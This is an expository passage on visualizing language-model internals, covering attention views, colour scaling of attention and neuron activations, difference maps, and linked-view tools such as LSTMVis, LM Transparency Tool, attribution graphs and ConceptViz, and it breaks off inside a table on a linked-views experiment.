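*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes three views, one of which, the model view, is a set of small multiples with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Each cell is a thumbnail of one head's attention on the current text, drawn as lines between two copies of the token list, with the updating tokens on the left and the tokens they attend to on the right. The thumbnails are too small to show words, so users recognise heads by shape. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) interpret horizontal stripes as tokens attending to themselves and a triangle as tokens attending to the first token. If the text has two sentences, a cross-hatch marks a head that connects one sentence to the other. Clicking a thumbnail enlarges it and shows the words.

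The rows of this grid have an order but the columns don't, so reading down a column doesn't give a meaningful comparison. The grid also quickly becomes too large for a page. Vig's printed example for BERT shows only 24 of the 144 heads, and the larger version of BERT has 384.

The attention-head view shows one layer at readable size. Each head has its own colour, and thicker lines represent larger weights. Users can superimpose several heads, or select one token to hide the lines from all the others. Vig used this view to compare two prompts that begin "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by "She" in one and "He" in the other. GPT-2 small continued the first as if "She" were the nurse and the second as if "He" were the doctor. In one head, "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor". Vig suggests that the model may encode gender bias. The two pictures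 are easy to compare because only one word changes, but the tool could not alter the head's attention to test whether it caused the continuations.

The neuron view shows how an attention head computes its weights. Its name is confusing because the "neurons" are entries in the query and key vectors, not neurons in the MLP. An earlier paper on the tool, Vig's *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), describes the columns from left to right. The selected token's query appears as a strip of 64 coloured cells, and each token it can attend to has a similar strip for its key. The next column shows the entry-by-entry products of the query and each key. The last two columns show the sum of the 64 products and the resulting attention weight. Positive numbers are blue, negative ones are orange, and stronger colours mean larger magnitudes.

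The column of products is the most useful because it shows which entries raise or lower a score. Vig examined a GPT-2 head, layer 1 head 10, in which attention fades with distance. The queries of all tokens except the first were nearly identical, and a handful of entries accounted for most of the fading. Some algebra shows how this could work. If the queries are the same, the score depends only on the key. Suppose it rises by a constant $\alpha$ from each position to the next. Then

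$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha j}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{\alpha k}} = a_{ii}\, e^{-\alpha (i-j)}$$

and attention shrinks by the same factor with every step back. The head never has to calculate a distance. The most recent token always has the highest score because the model hides the later ones. Vig proposed that editing the responsible entries could lengthen or shorten the head's reach, but did not try it.

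### Lines or matrices

*VisQA* (Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues, 2021), a tool for studying models that answer questions about images, uses matrices instead of BertViz's lines. In many of these matrices, one side lists the words of the question and the other lists objects the software detected in the image. Jaunet and colleagues chose matrices because a matrix is free of clutter and can show several heads at once by combining their cells. They concede that a matrix may also become crowded as the number of words grows.

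A GPT-2 head has 210 attention weights on a 20-token prompt. A matrix gives each weight its own cell, but a line diagram draws them all in the space between two lists of tokens, where two lines cross if the one that starts higher on the left ends lower on the right. A head that always attends to the previous token produces parallel lines, which are easier to read than a diagonal of dark cells because each line has a word at both ends. A head that spreads its attention evenly produces a tangle of 210 thin lines, and superimposing all 12 heads in a layer produces 2,520.

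Hiding weak lines reduces clutter but can make a head seem to be doing nothing. If the twentieth token attends equally to all 20 tokens, each weight is 0.05, and a threshold of 0.1 removes every line from that token, even though its weights still sum to 1. A matrix shows the same attention as a pale row.

Text length limits both designs. If a label needs 12 pixels, a screen 1,080 pixels high has room for 90 tokens. A matrix without labels can show more tokens, since a diagonal or a dark column is recognisable at one pixel per token, but a 120-pixel thumbnail still fits only 120 tokens at that scale. At 480 tokens, each pixel in the thumbnail represents 16 cells. If the software averages them, a single weight of 0.8 surrounded by zeros becomes 0.05.

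Jaunet and colleagues judged that experts could not go through all 136 of their model's attention maps in a reasonable time, so their overview shows each map as a coloured rectangle instead of a thumbnail. The colour depends on a "k-number", the smallest share of tokens in a row that accounts for 90% of the attention. The user chooses whether the rectangle shows the minimum, median or maximum k-number over the rows. Users view only one full map at a time.

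Lines work well for showing one attention head on one sentence, especially if each token has only a few strong connections. Matrices are better for diffuse attention and for comparing many heads.

### When different weights look the same

In this example, two heads each update the third token of a three-token prompt. Head A's weights are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, so nearly all its attention goes to one token. Head B's weights are 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, almost an even split. The table shows the numbers the software would convert to colour under three scales.

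| | Shared scale from 0 to 1 | Each panel from its minimum to its maximum | Each panel divided by its maximum | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Head B | 0.36, 0.32, 0.32 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.89, 0.89 | 1.58 |

The second scale subtracts a panel's smallest value and divides by the range, so A and B become identical. Many plotting programs do this by default when they draw a heat map. The user sees two heads that each pick out the first token and cannot see that one of them barely prefers it.

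Dividing each panel by its maximum distorts the weights less because it keeps zero at zero and preserves ratios within a panel. But the darkest cell still has the same colour in both panels, although the weights are 0.90 and 0.36. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) uses this scaling to select the most significant elements of each attention map, which is reasonable because each selection is made within one map.

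Entropy is a single number for how widely a row spreads its attention:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j} a_{ij} \log_2 a_{ij}$$

Vig and Belinkov use entropy to measure the dispersion of GPT-2's heads. Entropy is 0 if one token receives all the attention and $\log_2 n$ if $n$ tokens receive equal shares. For three tokens the maximum is 1.585 bits, and head B is only 0.002 bits below that. If a designer must stretch each panel to make faint patterns visible, printing the entropy beside it would at least warn the user that a pattern is faint. The k-number would also distinguish the two heads, because head A reaches 90% with one of its three tokens and head B reaches it only with all three.

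Separate scales are legitimate if readers only need to compare values within a panel. Vig and Belinkov draw a heat map for each part of speech, in which each cell shows the share of one head's attention that goes to that part of speech. They state in the caption that the scales differ between maps. Readers can see that layer 9 head 0 directs an unusually high 43% of its attention to nouns, against an average of 21%, but they can't use the colours to compare nouns with determiners.

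Even a shared scale can mislead if the panels contain different numbers of cells. *RECAP* (2026) draws layer-by-head heat maps for several models that process both images and text. Each cell is one head's share of the attention when the model attends to the image again. One map has 32 × 28 cells and another has 28 × 16. A share of 1% is about nine times the average in the first map and four and a half times the average in the second, so the same colour would mark a much more unusual head in the first.

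### Long rows and the first token

The same problem occurs inside a single matrix. The weights in each row sum to 1, and in GPT-2 the row for the $n$-th token has $n$ weights, so they average $1/n$. That is 0.5 in the second row, 0.05 in the twentieth and 0.002 in the five-hundredth. On a grey scale with 256 levels, a weight of 0.002 is less than one level from blank. The matrix fades from top to bottom, and users may conclude that later tokens attend to little, although they spread the same total over more tokens.

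Multiplying each weight by $n$ removes the fading. In any row, a value of 1 then means an equal share, and 3 means three times that. Early and late tokens can now be compared, but the cells no longer show shares of a head's attention, and the largest possible value rises from 2 in the second row to 500 in the five-hundredth. Entropy needs a similar correction. An entropy of 1.58 bits means that attention is almost perfectly even in a row of three tokens but quite concentrated in a row of twenty, where the maximum is 4.32 bits. Dividing by $\log_2 n$ puts both rows on a scale from 0 to 1.

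Heavy attention to the first token also makes panels hard to read on a shared scale. Vig and Belinkov found that in GPT-2 small, on sentences from Wikipedia, the first token received 57% of all attention on average, and over 97% in some heads. If a head gives 0.97 to the first token and divides the rest among 19 others, those 19 average 0.0016. On a shared scale from 0 to 1, the head's panel has one black column and otherwise looks empty.

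Vig and Belinkov therefore exclude the first token and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1 before computing entropy. Rescaling can mislead in the same way as stretching a panel. Weights of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 become 0.67 and 0.33 after the first is removed, but so do weights of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. The remaining tokens had 3% of the attention in the first case and 90% in the second. To limit this effect, they compute entropy only for tokens that give 90% or less of their attention to the first token. A display could similarly fade a rescaled row more when the remaining tokens originally had less of the attention.

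A logarithmic scale shows large and small weights together. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that raw attention matrices often look distorted because their values cover an extreme range. The paper takes the logarithm of each weight, clips anything below a chosen floor, and maps the result to the interval from 0 to 1. With the same floor in every panel, this is still a shared scale, but users can no longer read a cell's darkness as proportional to its weight. If the floor is 0.001, head A's weights of 0.90 and 0.05 become 0.98 and 0.57. The larger weight is 18 times the smaller, but its cell is less than twice as dark.

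Some questions require comparing values within a column of an attention map, where each column shows the attention one token receives. *LLM as Effective Streaming Processor* (2025) shows raw attention with and without the heavily attended column, and notes that raw values make it hard to see how different tokens attend to a particular one. It therefore rescales each column from its own minimum to its maximum. A reader can then see which tokens attend most to a given token, but can no longer tell whether that token receives much attention overall.

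### Putting neurons on one scale

Attention weights have a common range, as do the probabilities in a layer-by-position grid from the logit lens. The map of neuron personas avoids the issue because it draws categories. Activations are harder to put on a shared scale. The activation function in GPT-2's neurons never returns less than about −0.17, but it has no upper limit, and typical values can differ greatly between layers. If the panels for all layers share one scale for raw activations, the layer with the largest values sets that scale and the others may look blank. Giving each panel its own scale makes every layer look equally active.

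There are two common ways to put different neurons on the same footing. The z-score subtracts a neuron's mean activation $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The quantile of an activation $x$ is the fraction of tokens in a reference text on which the neuron's activation is lower than $x$. In the invented example below, two neurons respond to the same token. The neuron in an early layer has a mean activation of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the neuron in a late layer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.

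| Scale | Early neuron | Late neuron | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 0.5 | 3.0 | The same neuron on different tokens |
| z-score | 4.0 | 1.0 | How far each neuron is from its own average, in units of its usual variation |
| Quantile | 0.998 | 0.85 | How rare such a high value is for each neuron |

The late neuron has the larger raw activation, but the early neuron's activation is much more unusual for that neuron. A reader should look at the z-score or the quantile to see what is special about this token.

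Z-scores can make a frequently active neuron hard to see on a shared scale. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest, while another has an activation of 10 on half of all tokens and 0 on the rest. When both are at 10, their z-scores are about 32 and 1, so a scale that fits the first makes the second nearly invisible. Quantiles avoid this because they can't exceed 1, but they hide how extreme the top values are. If a neuron's activation exceeds 3 on only one token in a thousand, activations of 4 and 40 both have quantiles of at least 0.999.

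Z-scores also move zero to each neuron's mean. If blue marks positive values and orange marks negative ones, the late neuron would appear orange at a raw activation of 1.5, which is below its mean, even though it is adding a positive multiple of its vector to the residual stream.

The result also depends on the text that supplies the mean and standard deviation. A display that computes them from the current prompt will recolour every token when the user edits one word. Using such a short text also limits the scores, since no z-score among 20 tokens can exceed $\sqrt{19}$, or about 4.4, however extreme the activation. A large, fixed collection of reference text avoids both problems, and the display should name that collection.

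None of these scales measures a neuron's influence, which also depends on the vector that its activation multiplies. A modest activation with a long vector can add more to the residual stream than a large activation with a short one. Multiplying the activation by the vector's length gives the size of the contribution, which is the fairest simple basis for comparing neurons within a layer. Even a large contribution can have little effect if later layers don't use it or cancel it out.

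Importance scores for heads raise the same choice. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) describes normalising them by the total for the layer or for the whole model. If three heads in one layer score 2, 1 and 1 and three in another score 20, 10 and 10, dividing by each layer's total gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 in both. This identifies the leading head in each layer even when scores differ in size between layers. Dividing by the overall total of 44 gives the leading heads 0.05 and 0.45 respectively. This is the right basis for ranking all six heads together.

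### Drawing the difference itself

Users have to compare small multiples by eye. If they want to know what changed between two models or two prompts, the software can compute the difference and draw that instead.

*DeformAr* (Younes, 2025), a doctoral thesis, does this for BERT-style models before and after fine-tuning, which here meant further training to label the names of people, places and organisations in Arabic and English. For each sentence and each head, DeformAr turns the pretrained and fine-tuned models' attention matrices into two lists of numbers and computes their cosine similarity, the same measure that Dodrio uses for its semantic score. It then averages the similarities over the test set and draws them as a heat map of 12 layers by 12 heads. Layers 0 to 4 hardly changed in either language, while the largest changes were in layers 8 to 11. In English, similarity fell below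 0.8 for many heads in the last three layers, but fewer heads changed that much in Arabic.

A matrix of 144 numbers is much easier to scan than 288 attention patterns, but cosine similarity doesn't show the direction of a change. In the earlier example, the similarity is 0.68 whether a head goes from A's weights to B's or from B's to A's. Subtracting the old weights from the new would give −0.54, +0.27 and +0.27 for the first change, and the same values with opposite signs for the second.

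Younes acknowledges that the heat map shows which heads changed but not how, and uses BertViz side by side to see the changes. The thesis examines the most altered head in each language for one sentence. In Arabic, fine-tuning shifted most of the attention onto the marker at the end of the sentence. In English, it spread attention from that marker to other tokens. The heat map shows both of these nearly opposite changes as low similarity.

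A dominant token can also hide change. If a head's weights go from 0.97, 0.03 and 0 to 0.97, 0 and 0.03, all the weight outside the first token has moved, but the similarity is still 0.999. In 2021, *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* partly checked for this kind of problem by repeating the comparison for several tasks with only the part of attention that contributes to the model's output, which depends less on such markers. It reached the same conclusion as earlier work with ordinary attention.

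In some of DeformAr's similarity maps, darker cells mean that a head changed more, while in others they mean that it changed less. A user who moves between them without checking the legend will mistake the heads that changed least for those that changed most.

A signed difference preserves the direction of a change. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) compares how a model attends to several documents under different prompts. It converts each layer's or head's attention to the documents into shares that sum to 1, then subtracts one prompt's shares from another's. Red means a document's share rose, and blue means it fell. Converting to shares removes changes in the total. If a head's attention to two documents falls from 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.15 and 0.05, the shares remain 75% and 25%, and the map is blank. This correctly shows that attention was not reallocated among the documents, but a user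 who wants to know whether the head still attends to them as much needs the raw difference, which is negative for both.

A difference map doesn't show the starting values, so a rise from 0.05 to 0.10 looks the same as one from 0.80 to 0.85. It also assumes that the two heads in each comparison correspond. DeformAr can compare layer 10 head 7 in the pretrained model with the same head in the fine-tuned model because the second started as a copy of the first. Jaunet and colleagues point out that heads in a layer have no order, so a head in one model may have the same function as a differently numbered head in another. They searched all the heads in a layer to find the match.

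### Experiments with separate panels

Two well-known experiments tested whether people read separate panels better than the alternatives. One of them, *Graphical Perception of Multiple Time Series* (Javed, McDonnel and Elmqvist, 2010), compared four ways to show several time series. Two of these put all the series in one chart, either as ordinary lines or as filled areas that weave in front of one another. The other two, small multiples and horizon graphs, give each series its own chart. Horizon graphs save height by folding the tall parts of a curve back over the base in darker colours.

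Sixteen engineering students, all in at least their second year, had to find the series with the highest value at a marked time, find the one that rose most over the whole period, and compare values at widely separated places. The experimenters varied the number of series and the height available, and recorded time and correctness. Separate charts were generally more efficient for comparisons across a wide stretch of the display, while shared charts were generally more efficient for comparisons within a small part of it, where lines overlap less. Splitting a fixed height among $N$ charts leaves each with only $1/N$ of it, and very short line charts are harder to read.

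*Effectiveness of Animation in Trend Visualization* (Robertson, Fernandez and colleagues, 2008) compared small multiples with animation, using United Nations statistics such as life expectancy and infant mortality from 1975 to 2000. In the animation, a bubble for each country moved around a chart for ten seconds. A second display drew every country's path on one chart, and the small multiples gave each country its own panel with its path on shared axes. Participants answered 24 questions, half with 18 countries on the screen and half with 80. One group explored the data on their own, and another watched a presentation. The experiment had 864 trials.

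When people explored the data, both static displays were significantly faster than animation, and small multiples were more accurate, by 10% according to University of Washington lecture slides. In presentations, animation was the fastest and participants enjoyed it, but it led to many errors. Robertson and colleagues estimated informally that all three displays become too crowded at around 200 items. That limit would allow a small multiple for each head of GPT-2, but not for each of Llama-3.1-70B's 5,120 heads.

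Other results are mixed. *Animation, Small Multiples, and the Effect of Mental Map Preservation in Dynamic Graphs* (2011) found small multiples significantly faster overall than animation for networks that change over time. But Robertson and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and colleagues in which animated maps beat small multiples on speed and accuracy. They note that each of Griffin's panels showed one moment in time, whereas each of their own panels showed one country's entire path. The content of each panel may therefore matter as much as the decision to use panels.

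None of these experiments tested displays of language models. Their participants read curves, bubbles, maps and networks, and most of the questions had answers visible on the chart. The experiments also provide little evidence about shared scales, because Javed and colleagues and Robertson and colleagues gave all their panels the same axes. Javed and colleagues call this "clearly important" but did not test the alternative. The closest evidence is a finding from a different study, reported in the University of Washington slides, that rescaling the axes during an animated transition makes changes harder to perceive. The slides recommend a common scale. The case for shared scales in attention displays rests mostly on arithmetic like that for heads A and B.

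The comparison with animation is still relevant to the many tools that show one layer at a time and provide a slider or menu for moving to the next. Their users have to remember one layer while looking at another, much as viewers of an animation do. If the results carry over, someone looking for the layer where a pattern first appears would do better with 12 small panels in view at once. A lecturer who already knows which layer that is could reasonably use the slider.

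## Linked views

A grid of small charts lets a user compare heads with each other, or layers with each other, but many questions about a model involve more than one kind of object. For example, a user may want to know which head moved information from "dog" to the last position, and which words that head made more likely. A single chart of tokens, heads, neurons and example passages would be unreadable, so designers give each its own view and link the views.

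### From a click to a redraw

*Snap-together visualization* (North and Shneiderman, 2000) describes linking in database terms. Each view displays a table, and each mark in the view represents one row, identified by a unique key. A link between two views is a join, a rule for matching keys in one table with keys in the other. When the user selects a mark, the software finds the matching keys in the other table and acts on their marks, such as by highlighting them or scrolling to them.

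Some joins are one-to-one, such as the join between a token in a sentence and its row in a head's attention matrix. Others are one-to-many, as in a file browser, where selecting a folder loads the files inside it. Links in North and Shneiderman's system worked in both directions, and users could chain them so that one click changed three or more views.

The table shows how this applies to a language model.

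| The user selects | Key | Matching items in another view | Redraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token | Prompt and position | The weights with which a head updates that position | Outline one row of the matrix |
| A head | Layer and head number | All the head's weights on the current prompt | Load a new matrix |
| A neuron | Layer and index | Passages on which the neuron is active | Load the passages |
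| A feature | Dictionary and index | Other features that it affects | Highlight the arrows to them |
| A prompt | Identifier | Every value that the model computed from it | Redraw all the views |

Linked views can join tokens, heads and prompts exactly, but joining neurons or features requires a cut-off. A neuron has some activation on every token, so the designer has to choose how much counts as "active". Effects between features also vary in degree, so they need a cut-off too. The cut-off determines which items the software treats as related and filters out the rest.

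### Marking a phrase in LSTMVis

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2018) is an early example of linked views for recurrent networks, the usual language models before transformers. A recurrent network processes one word at a time and updates a single vector, $h_t = \mathrm{RNN}(x_t, h_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ represents the current word and $h_{t-1}$ is the vector after the previous word. LSTMVis draws each entry in $h_t$, called a unit, as a line that rises and falls across the sentence.

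Hundreds of overlapping lines are hard to read. In an early prototype, users picked out lines by marking a range of values above each word. This was cumbersome for long phrases and felt disconnected from the text, so Strobelt and colleagues moved the selection to the words. The user now drags across a phrase and sets a threshold $\ell$, and the software selects the units whose values are at least $\ell$ at every word in the phrase.

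One of their examples is the phrase "a little prince". The values below are invented.

| Unit | of | a | little | prince | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| F | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 | 0.0 |

A threshold of 0.3 selects units A, B, C and D, and raising it to 0.6 removes D. The user can also require units to be off just before the phrase, which removes B, or just after it, which removes C. Only A turns on and off exactly at the boundaries of the phrase.

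The software next searches a large body of text for other passages where the same units are on. It ranks passages by the size of the overlap, $|S_1 \cap S_2|$, where $S_1$ is the set of selected units and $S_2$ is the set of units that are on throughout the passage. It breaks ties in favour of passages with fewer additional units on. If the user has selected A, B and C, a passage with exactly those three on comes first, one with A, B, C, D and E on comes second, and one with only A and B on comes third. A passage with nearly every unit on, including A, B and C, would also outrank the third, although the user would learn little from it about those three units in particular.

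The best 50 passages appear one per row. Heat maps beside them show how many selected units are on at each word and, if the user has supplied annotations, each word's part of speech. Pointing at a word in a passage highlights its cell in each heat map.

The search leaves out unit E because it drops below the threshold for a single word, and unit F because it is strongly negative throughout the phrase. A strongly negative value may be just as informative as a strongly positive one. To save time, the software also skips passages where too few of the selected units exceed the threshold.

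Another limitation is that the user sees only successful matches. Strobelt and colleagues trained a network with 650 hidden states on newspaper text and selected noun phrases such as "a very marked improvement". Nearly all of the 50 matches were noun phrases. But if the network used this pattern for only one noun phrase in ten, the screen could look the same, because 50 good matches would still be easy to find. They acknowledge that the tool can't confirm the hypothesis that the pattern represents noun phrases. They therefore worked outside the tool and found the selected units for every multi-word phrase in an annotated collection. A projection of these patterns largely separated noun phrases from verb phrases. This is better evidence than the 50 matches because it includes the phrases that the search would have left out.

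Strobelt and colleagues also tried opening with an overview, but projections and summary statistics revealed few interpretable patterns in large datasets. They tested automatic filtering too, but dropped it because the results were harder to interpret without their connection to the data. Few visitors to the project's website explored on their own. The site had about 19,500 page views in 300 days, but only about 10% of users tried the online demonstration, and most of those kept to the datasets in the introductory video.

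### From a prediction back to heads and neurons

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan et al., 2024) starts from a prediction and works backwards. It is built for transformers such as GPT-2 and Llama-2 and has been tested on models with up to 30 billion parameters.

The user enters a sentence and clicks a triangle at the top of one token's column to choose a prediction. The software treats the model's computation as a graph. Each column has two circles per layer, which represent the residual stream at that position after the attention block and after the MLP block. Lines between columns represent attention, and squares represent MLP blocks. Starting from the chosen prediction, the software estimates how important each incoming connection is, keeps those above a threshold and repeats the process from the circles it reaches. It displays only the paths that remain.

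Clicking an attention line shows the head most responsible for it and the importance of the other heads in that layer. Selecting a head opens a matrix of its attention weights and a matrix of its contributions. The contribution matrix also takes the vectors into account, and each of its rows sums to the head's overall importance at that step. A token with a large weight but a negligible vector is therefore dark in the attention matrix and pale in the contribution matrix.

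Clicking a square lists the neurons that contributed most, which may differ from the neurons with the highest activations. Clicking a circle applies the logit lens to the state it represents and lists the tokens that the last block promoted or suppressed. The user can then narrow this list to the effect of one head or neuron. A setting controls whether the software normalises a state before converting it to tokens, so two users may see different tokens for the same circle.

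The tool estimates importance with an attribution method that doesn't change anything inside the model. For this reason, Tufanov and colleagues describe the method as about 100 times faster than activation-patching methods. They expect the tool to help researchers generate hypotheses faster, but they report no user study.

Users can adjust the threshold but, like a threshold on attention lines, it can hide many small contributions. Suppose 40% of the new state at a position comes from its own previous state and 3% from each of 20 other tokens. A threshold of 4% removes all 20 lines, even though those tokens together supplied 60% of the state. In this graph, everything earlier on those paths also disappears, unless another path leads to it.

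### Graphs of features and groups of features

Attribution graphs also trace a prediction backwards, but most of their nodes are features. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic researchers replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, which computes sparse features from the residual stream and uses them to approximate the MLPs' outputs in the same and later layers. The replacement model's output matched the original's in only about half of cases. The graph for a prompt therefore includes error nodes for the part of the MLPs' output that the features don't reproduce.

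In May 2025, Anthropic released software for tracing open-weight models, along with an interface on the website Neuronpedia. The announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), says the software's graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output. The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes the direct effect of each active feature, error node and input token on every other feature and on the scores of possible next tokens.

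In a well-known example, the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Reaching the answer, Austin, by reasoning requires an intermediate step, Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. The user generates a graph for the prompt and selects a node, which highlights its connections and shows passages on which its feature is active. After finding several features that seem to concern Texas, the user can combine them into a group, or supernode, and place it between groups for Dallas and Austin in a smaller graph. Since August 2025, Neuronpedia users have also been able to test this explanation by changing the activation of a node or group.

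*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2026) reports that even short prompts produce graphs with thousands of nodes, so the software has to prune the graph before anyone can read it. A common method is to rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until together they account for a chosen share of the total. Neuronpedia's file format includes an optional default threshold based on each node's influence, with 0.8 as an example value.

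This rule handles many small effects better than a fixed cut-off does. In the previous example, a cumulative threshold of 0.8 keeps the position's own state and 14 of the 20 tokens, which together account for 82% of the influence. The user can also tell roughly how much is missing. But the six omitted tokens are just as important as the 14 that remain, so the choice of which to omit is arbitrary. In a graph with thousands of nodes, the missing fifth of the influence could include a second, more diffuse route to the same answer.

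The original graphs also omit information for reasons other than pruning. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of third-party notes on the paper, points out that they show the information that heads move but not why a head attends to a particular position. They are also hard to read when a feature prevents an output. According to the same notes, about 25% of prompts yield satisfying insight, so published examples are probably clearer than the graph a new user will get.

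In 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs that include attention features, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. The interface draws attention features as triangles to distinguish them from transcoder features. The graphs show attention as part of how the model reaches an answer, but they were available for only one model, Qwen3-1.7B.

Grouping features is slow. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) cites an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to analyse one prompt, and adds that different researchers sort features into inconsistent categories. Its method runs a set of short prompts that mention the same concept in different contexts, records how each feature responds, and groups features that respond alike. On a measure called "peak-token consistency", these groups scored 0.425, which was 2.3 times the score for groups based on geometric similarity.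 A person still has to approve the list of concepts.

The evidence for this method came from a small model and short factual prompts. The accompanying post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, reports low confidence that the method would work on long chains of reasoning or on larger models without changes. The planned tests that change the features had not been run when the post appeared. Features that respond alike may still have different effects on the answer, so consistency within a group is weak evidence that the group acts as one step.

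*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) uses a simpler method, in which a language model groups features by their descriptions. On a task like the Dallas example, the model produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. Its groups scored as interpretable as human-made ones on automated measures. These results are strong evidence that the method can save labour, but they show less about whether the groups are correct. The task was built around a known intermediate step, and the model is given only the descriptions. If a Texas feature is described as "place names", the model may put it in the wrong group.

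An automatic method on Neuronpedia can also improve descriptions by giving short labels of the form "Say _" to features that promote a particular output. For the Dallas prompt, a label such as "Say Austin" distinguishes a feature that makes "Austin" more likely from one that responds to "Austin" in the input. Grouping the two features together would make the last step of the graph unclear.

### From a concept to a feature in six views

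*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) builds its concept search around sparse autoencoders for the residual stream of Gemma-2-2b, a 26-layer Google model. Each layer has one autoencoder with 16,384 features, for a total of 425,984. In the main demonstration, the user looks for features related to plants.

The first view is a search box. The software converts the query and all the feature descriptions into vectors that represent their meaning, then compares the query with each description by cosine similarity. A chart shows the similarity scores of the 2,000 closest features, less than half a percent of the total. A language model also suggests clearer queries, and the user accepts one of them, "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture".

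The second view recommends a layer. The software counts how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 most similar features come from each layer, ranks the layers on each count, and averages the three ranks. Suppose one layer ranks first, second and sixth, and another ranks third, third and second. Their averages are 3 and 2.67, so the software recommends the second layer, even though the first has more of the 10 most similar features. This method suits someone who wants to browse many related features, but it could send someone looking for the one feature that best represents plants to the wrong layer.

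After the user chooses layer 4, the third view shows a map of that layer's features and marks the query with a red pin. Zooming in replaces 10 broad clusters with 30 and then 90 narrower ones. UMAP positions the features using their descriptions rather than their directions in the model, so two features described as "references to plants" will be neighbours even if their directions are unrelated.

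Clicking feature 983 opens the fourth view, which compares the feature's description with its behaviour. Each square in a matrix represents a passage. Its horizontal position shows how closely the passage's meaning matches the description, and its vertical position shows how strongly the passage activates the feature. For a good description, the passages should fall near the diagonal. Selecting part of the matrix updates a bar chart of the tokens with the highest activation. In the demonstration, one passage activated the feature strongly but had low similarity to the description. It used "plant" to mean a factory, so the feature responded to the word even when it didn't refer to vegetation.

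Of these examples, this one best supports linked views. The description, the activation and the passage were each correct, and the problem appeared only when the user could move between them.

In the fifth view, the user types new text and sees the feature's activation on each token. Selecting a token highlights other features on the map that are active on it. When a user selected superhero names, the software found several features that shared little else with the original. But feature 9638, a close neighbour on the map, responded to Harry Potter and not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the monkey hero of Chinese legend. The user concluded that it represented characters from entertainment franchises. The sixth view lets the user change the feature's activation while the model generates text. Li and colleagues also ran a study with 12 participants.

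Most of ConceptViz's omissions are set before the user types a query. It covers features from the residual stream but not from attention heads or MLPs. Its descriptions and example passages come from a sample of 36,864 text segments, so a feature for a rare subject may have few good examples. Users can spot a bad description in the matrix, but only for a feature they have already found.

### The costs of more views

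*Guidelines for Using Multiple Views in Information Visualization* (Baldonado, Woodruff and Kuchinsky, 2000) gives eight rules for displays like these. The rules came from a workshop discussion and the designers' own experience, so they are expert advice rather than experimental results. Kong (2004) summarises them in slides, with the benefits and drawbacks of each.

Three of the rules are to add views when the data or users are diverse, when two views together reveal a correlation or disagreement, or when dividing complex data makes it manageable. The fourth is to use as few views as possible. According to Kong's summary, each extra view takes computing power, screen space and time to learn, but with too few views, users have to remember more and work harder to make comparisons. The rules don't specify when to stop adding views. In the plant example, the discovery about factories needed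 only the matrix and the passages, so those two views deserve screen space more than the map does.

Linked views can also split the user's attention. If clicking a node changes a list on the far side of the screen, the user may not notice. Baldonado and colleagues recommend using highlighting and layout to make relationships obvious, and cues such as movement to direct attention to the right view at the right time. Even people who build the links themselves can lose track of them. North and Shneiderman asked six people to build linked displays of census data after 30 to 45 minutes of training. All six succeeded, but with three or more views they sometimes forgot which links they had made and had to check them one by one.

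Their rule of consistency covers colour, among other things. In ConceptViz, red marks the query on the map but low activation in the matrix, so a user who associates red with the concept of interest may read the matrix backwards. Li and colleagues do keep colours consistent as the user zooms in on the map. They give each small cluster a hue close to that of the larger cluster it came from, and set a minimum colour distance between clusters at the same level. The distance calculation should account for hue being circular. Hues of 0.01 and 0.99 are both red, but simple subtraction puts them far apart.

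Linked views should also handle filters consistently. If a user raises the threshold in one view, the others should either drop the same items or indicate that they still include them. Otherwise, an attention matrix may remain on the screen after the line that led to it has disappeared. A short notice, such as "38 of 2,400 nodes, 80% of total influence", would take up almost no space and would let the user see that a filter is on. It would be especially useful on a shared graph, where the reader didn't choose the threshold.

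### An experiment on the link itself

A display with linked views shows more information than a single view and also connects its parts. North and Shneiderman separated the effects of these two differences in a second study. Eighteen students and staff answered questions about 45 US states with three interfaces. The first was a long scrolling report. The second added a list of state names beside the report. In the third, clicking a name in the list also scrolled the report to that state. Everyone used all three interfaces for nine tasks, and the experimenters varied the order of the interfaces. They measured the time to a correct answer.

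| What the task required | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the list of names (three tasks) | How many states begin with M? | Both interfaces with a list were faster than the report alone, with no significant difference between them |
| A position in the list and one detail (one task) | What is the population of the sixth state from the bottom? | The linked interface was faster than both others, and the unlinked list had a marginal advantage over the report |
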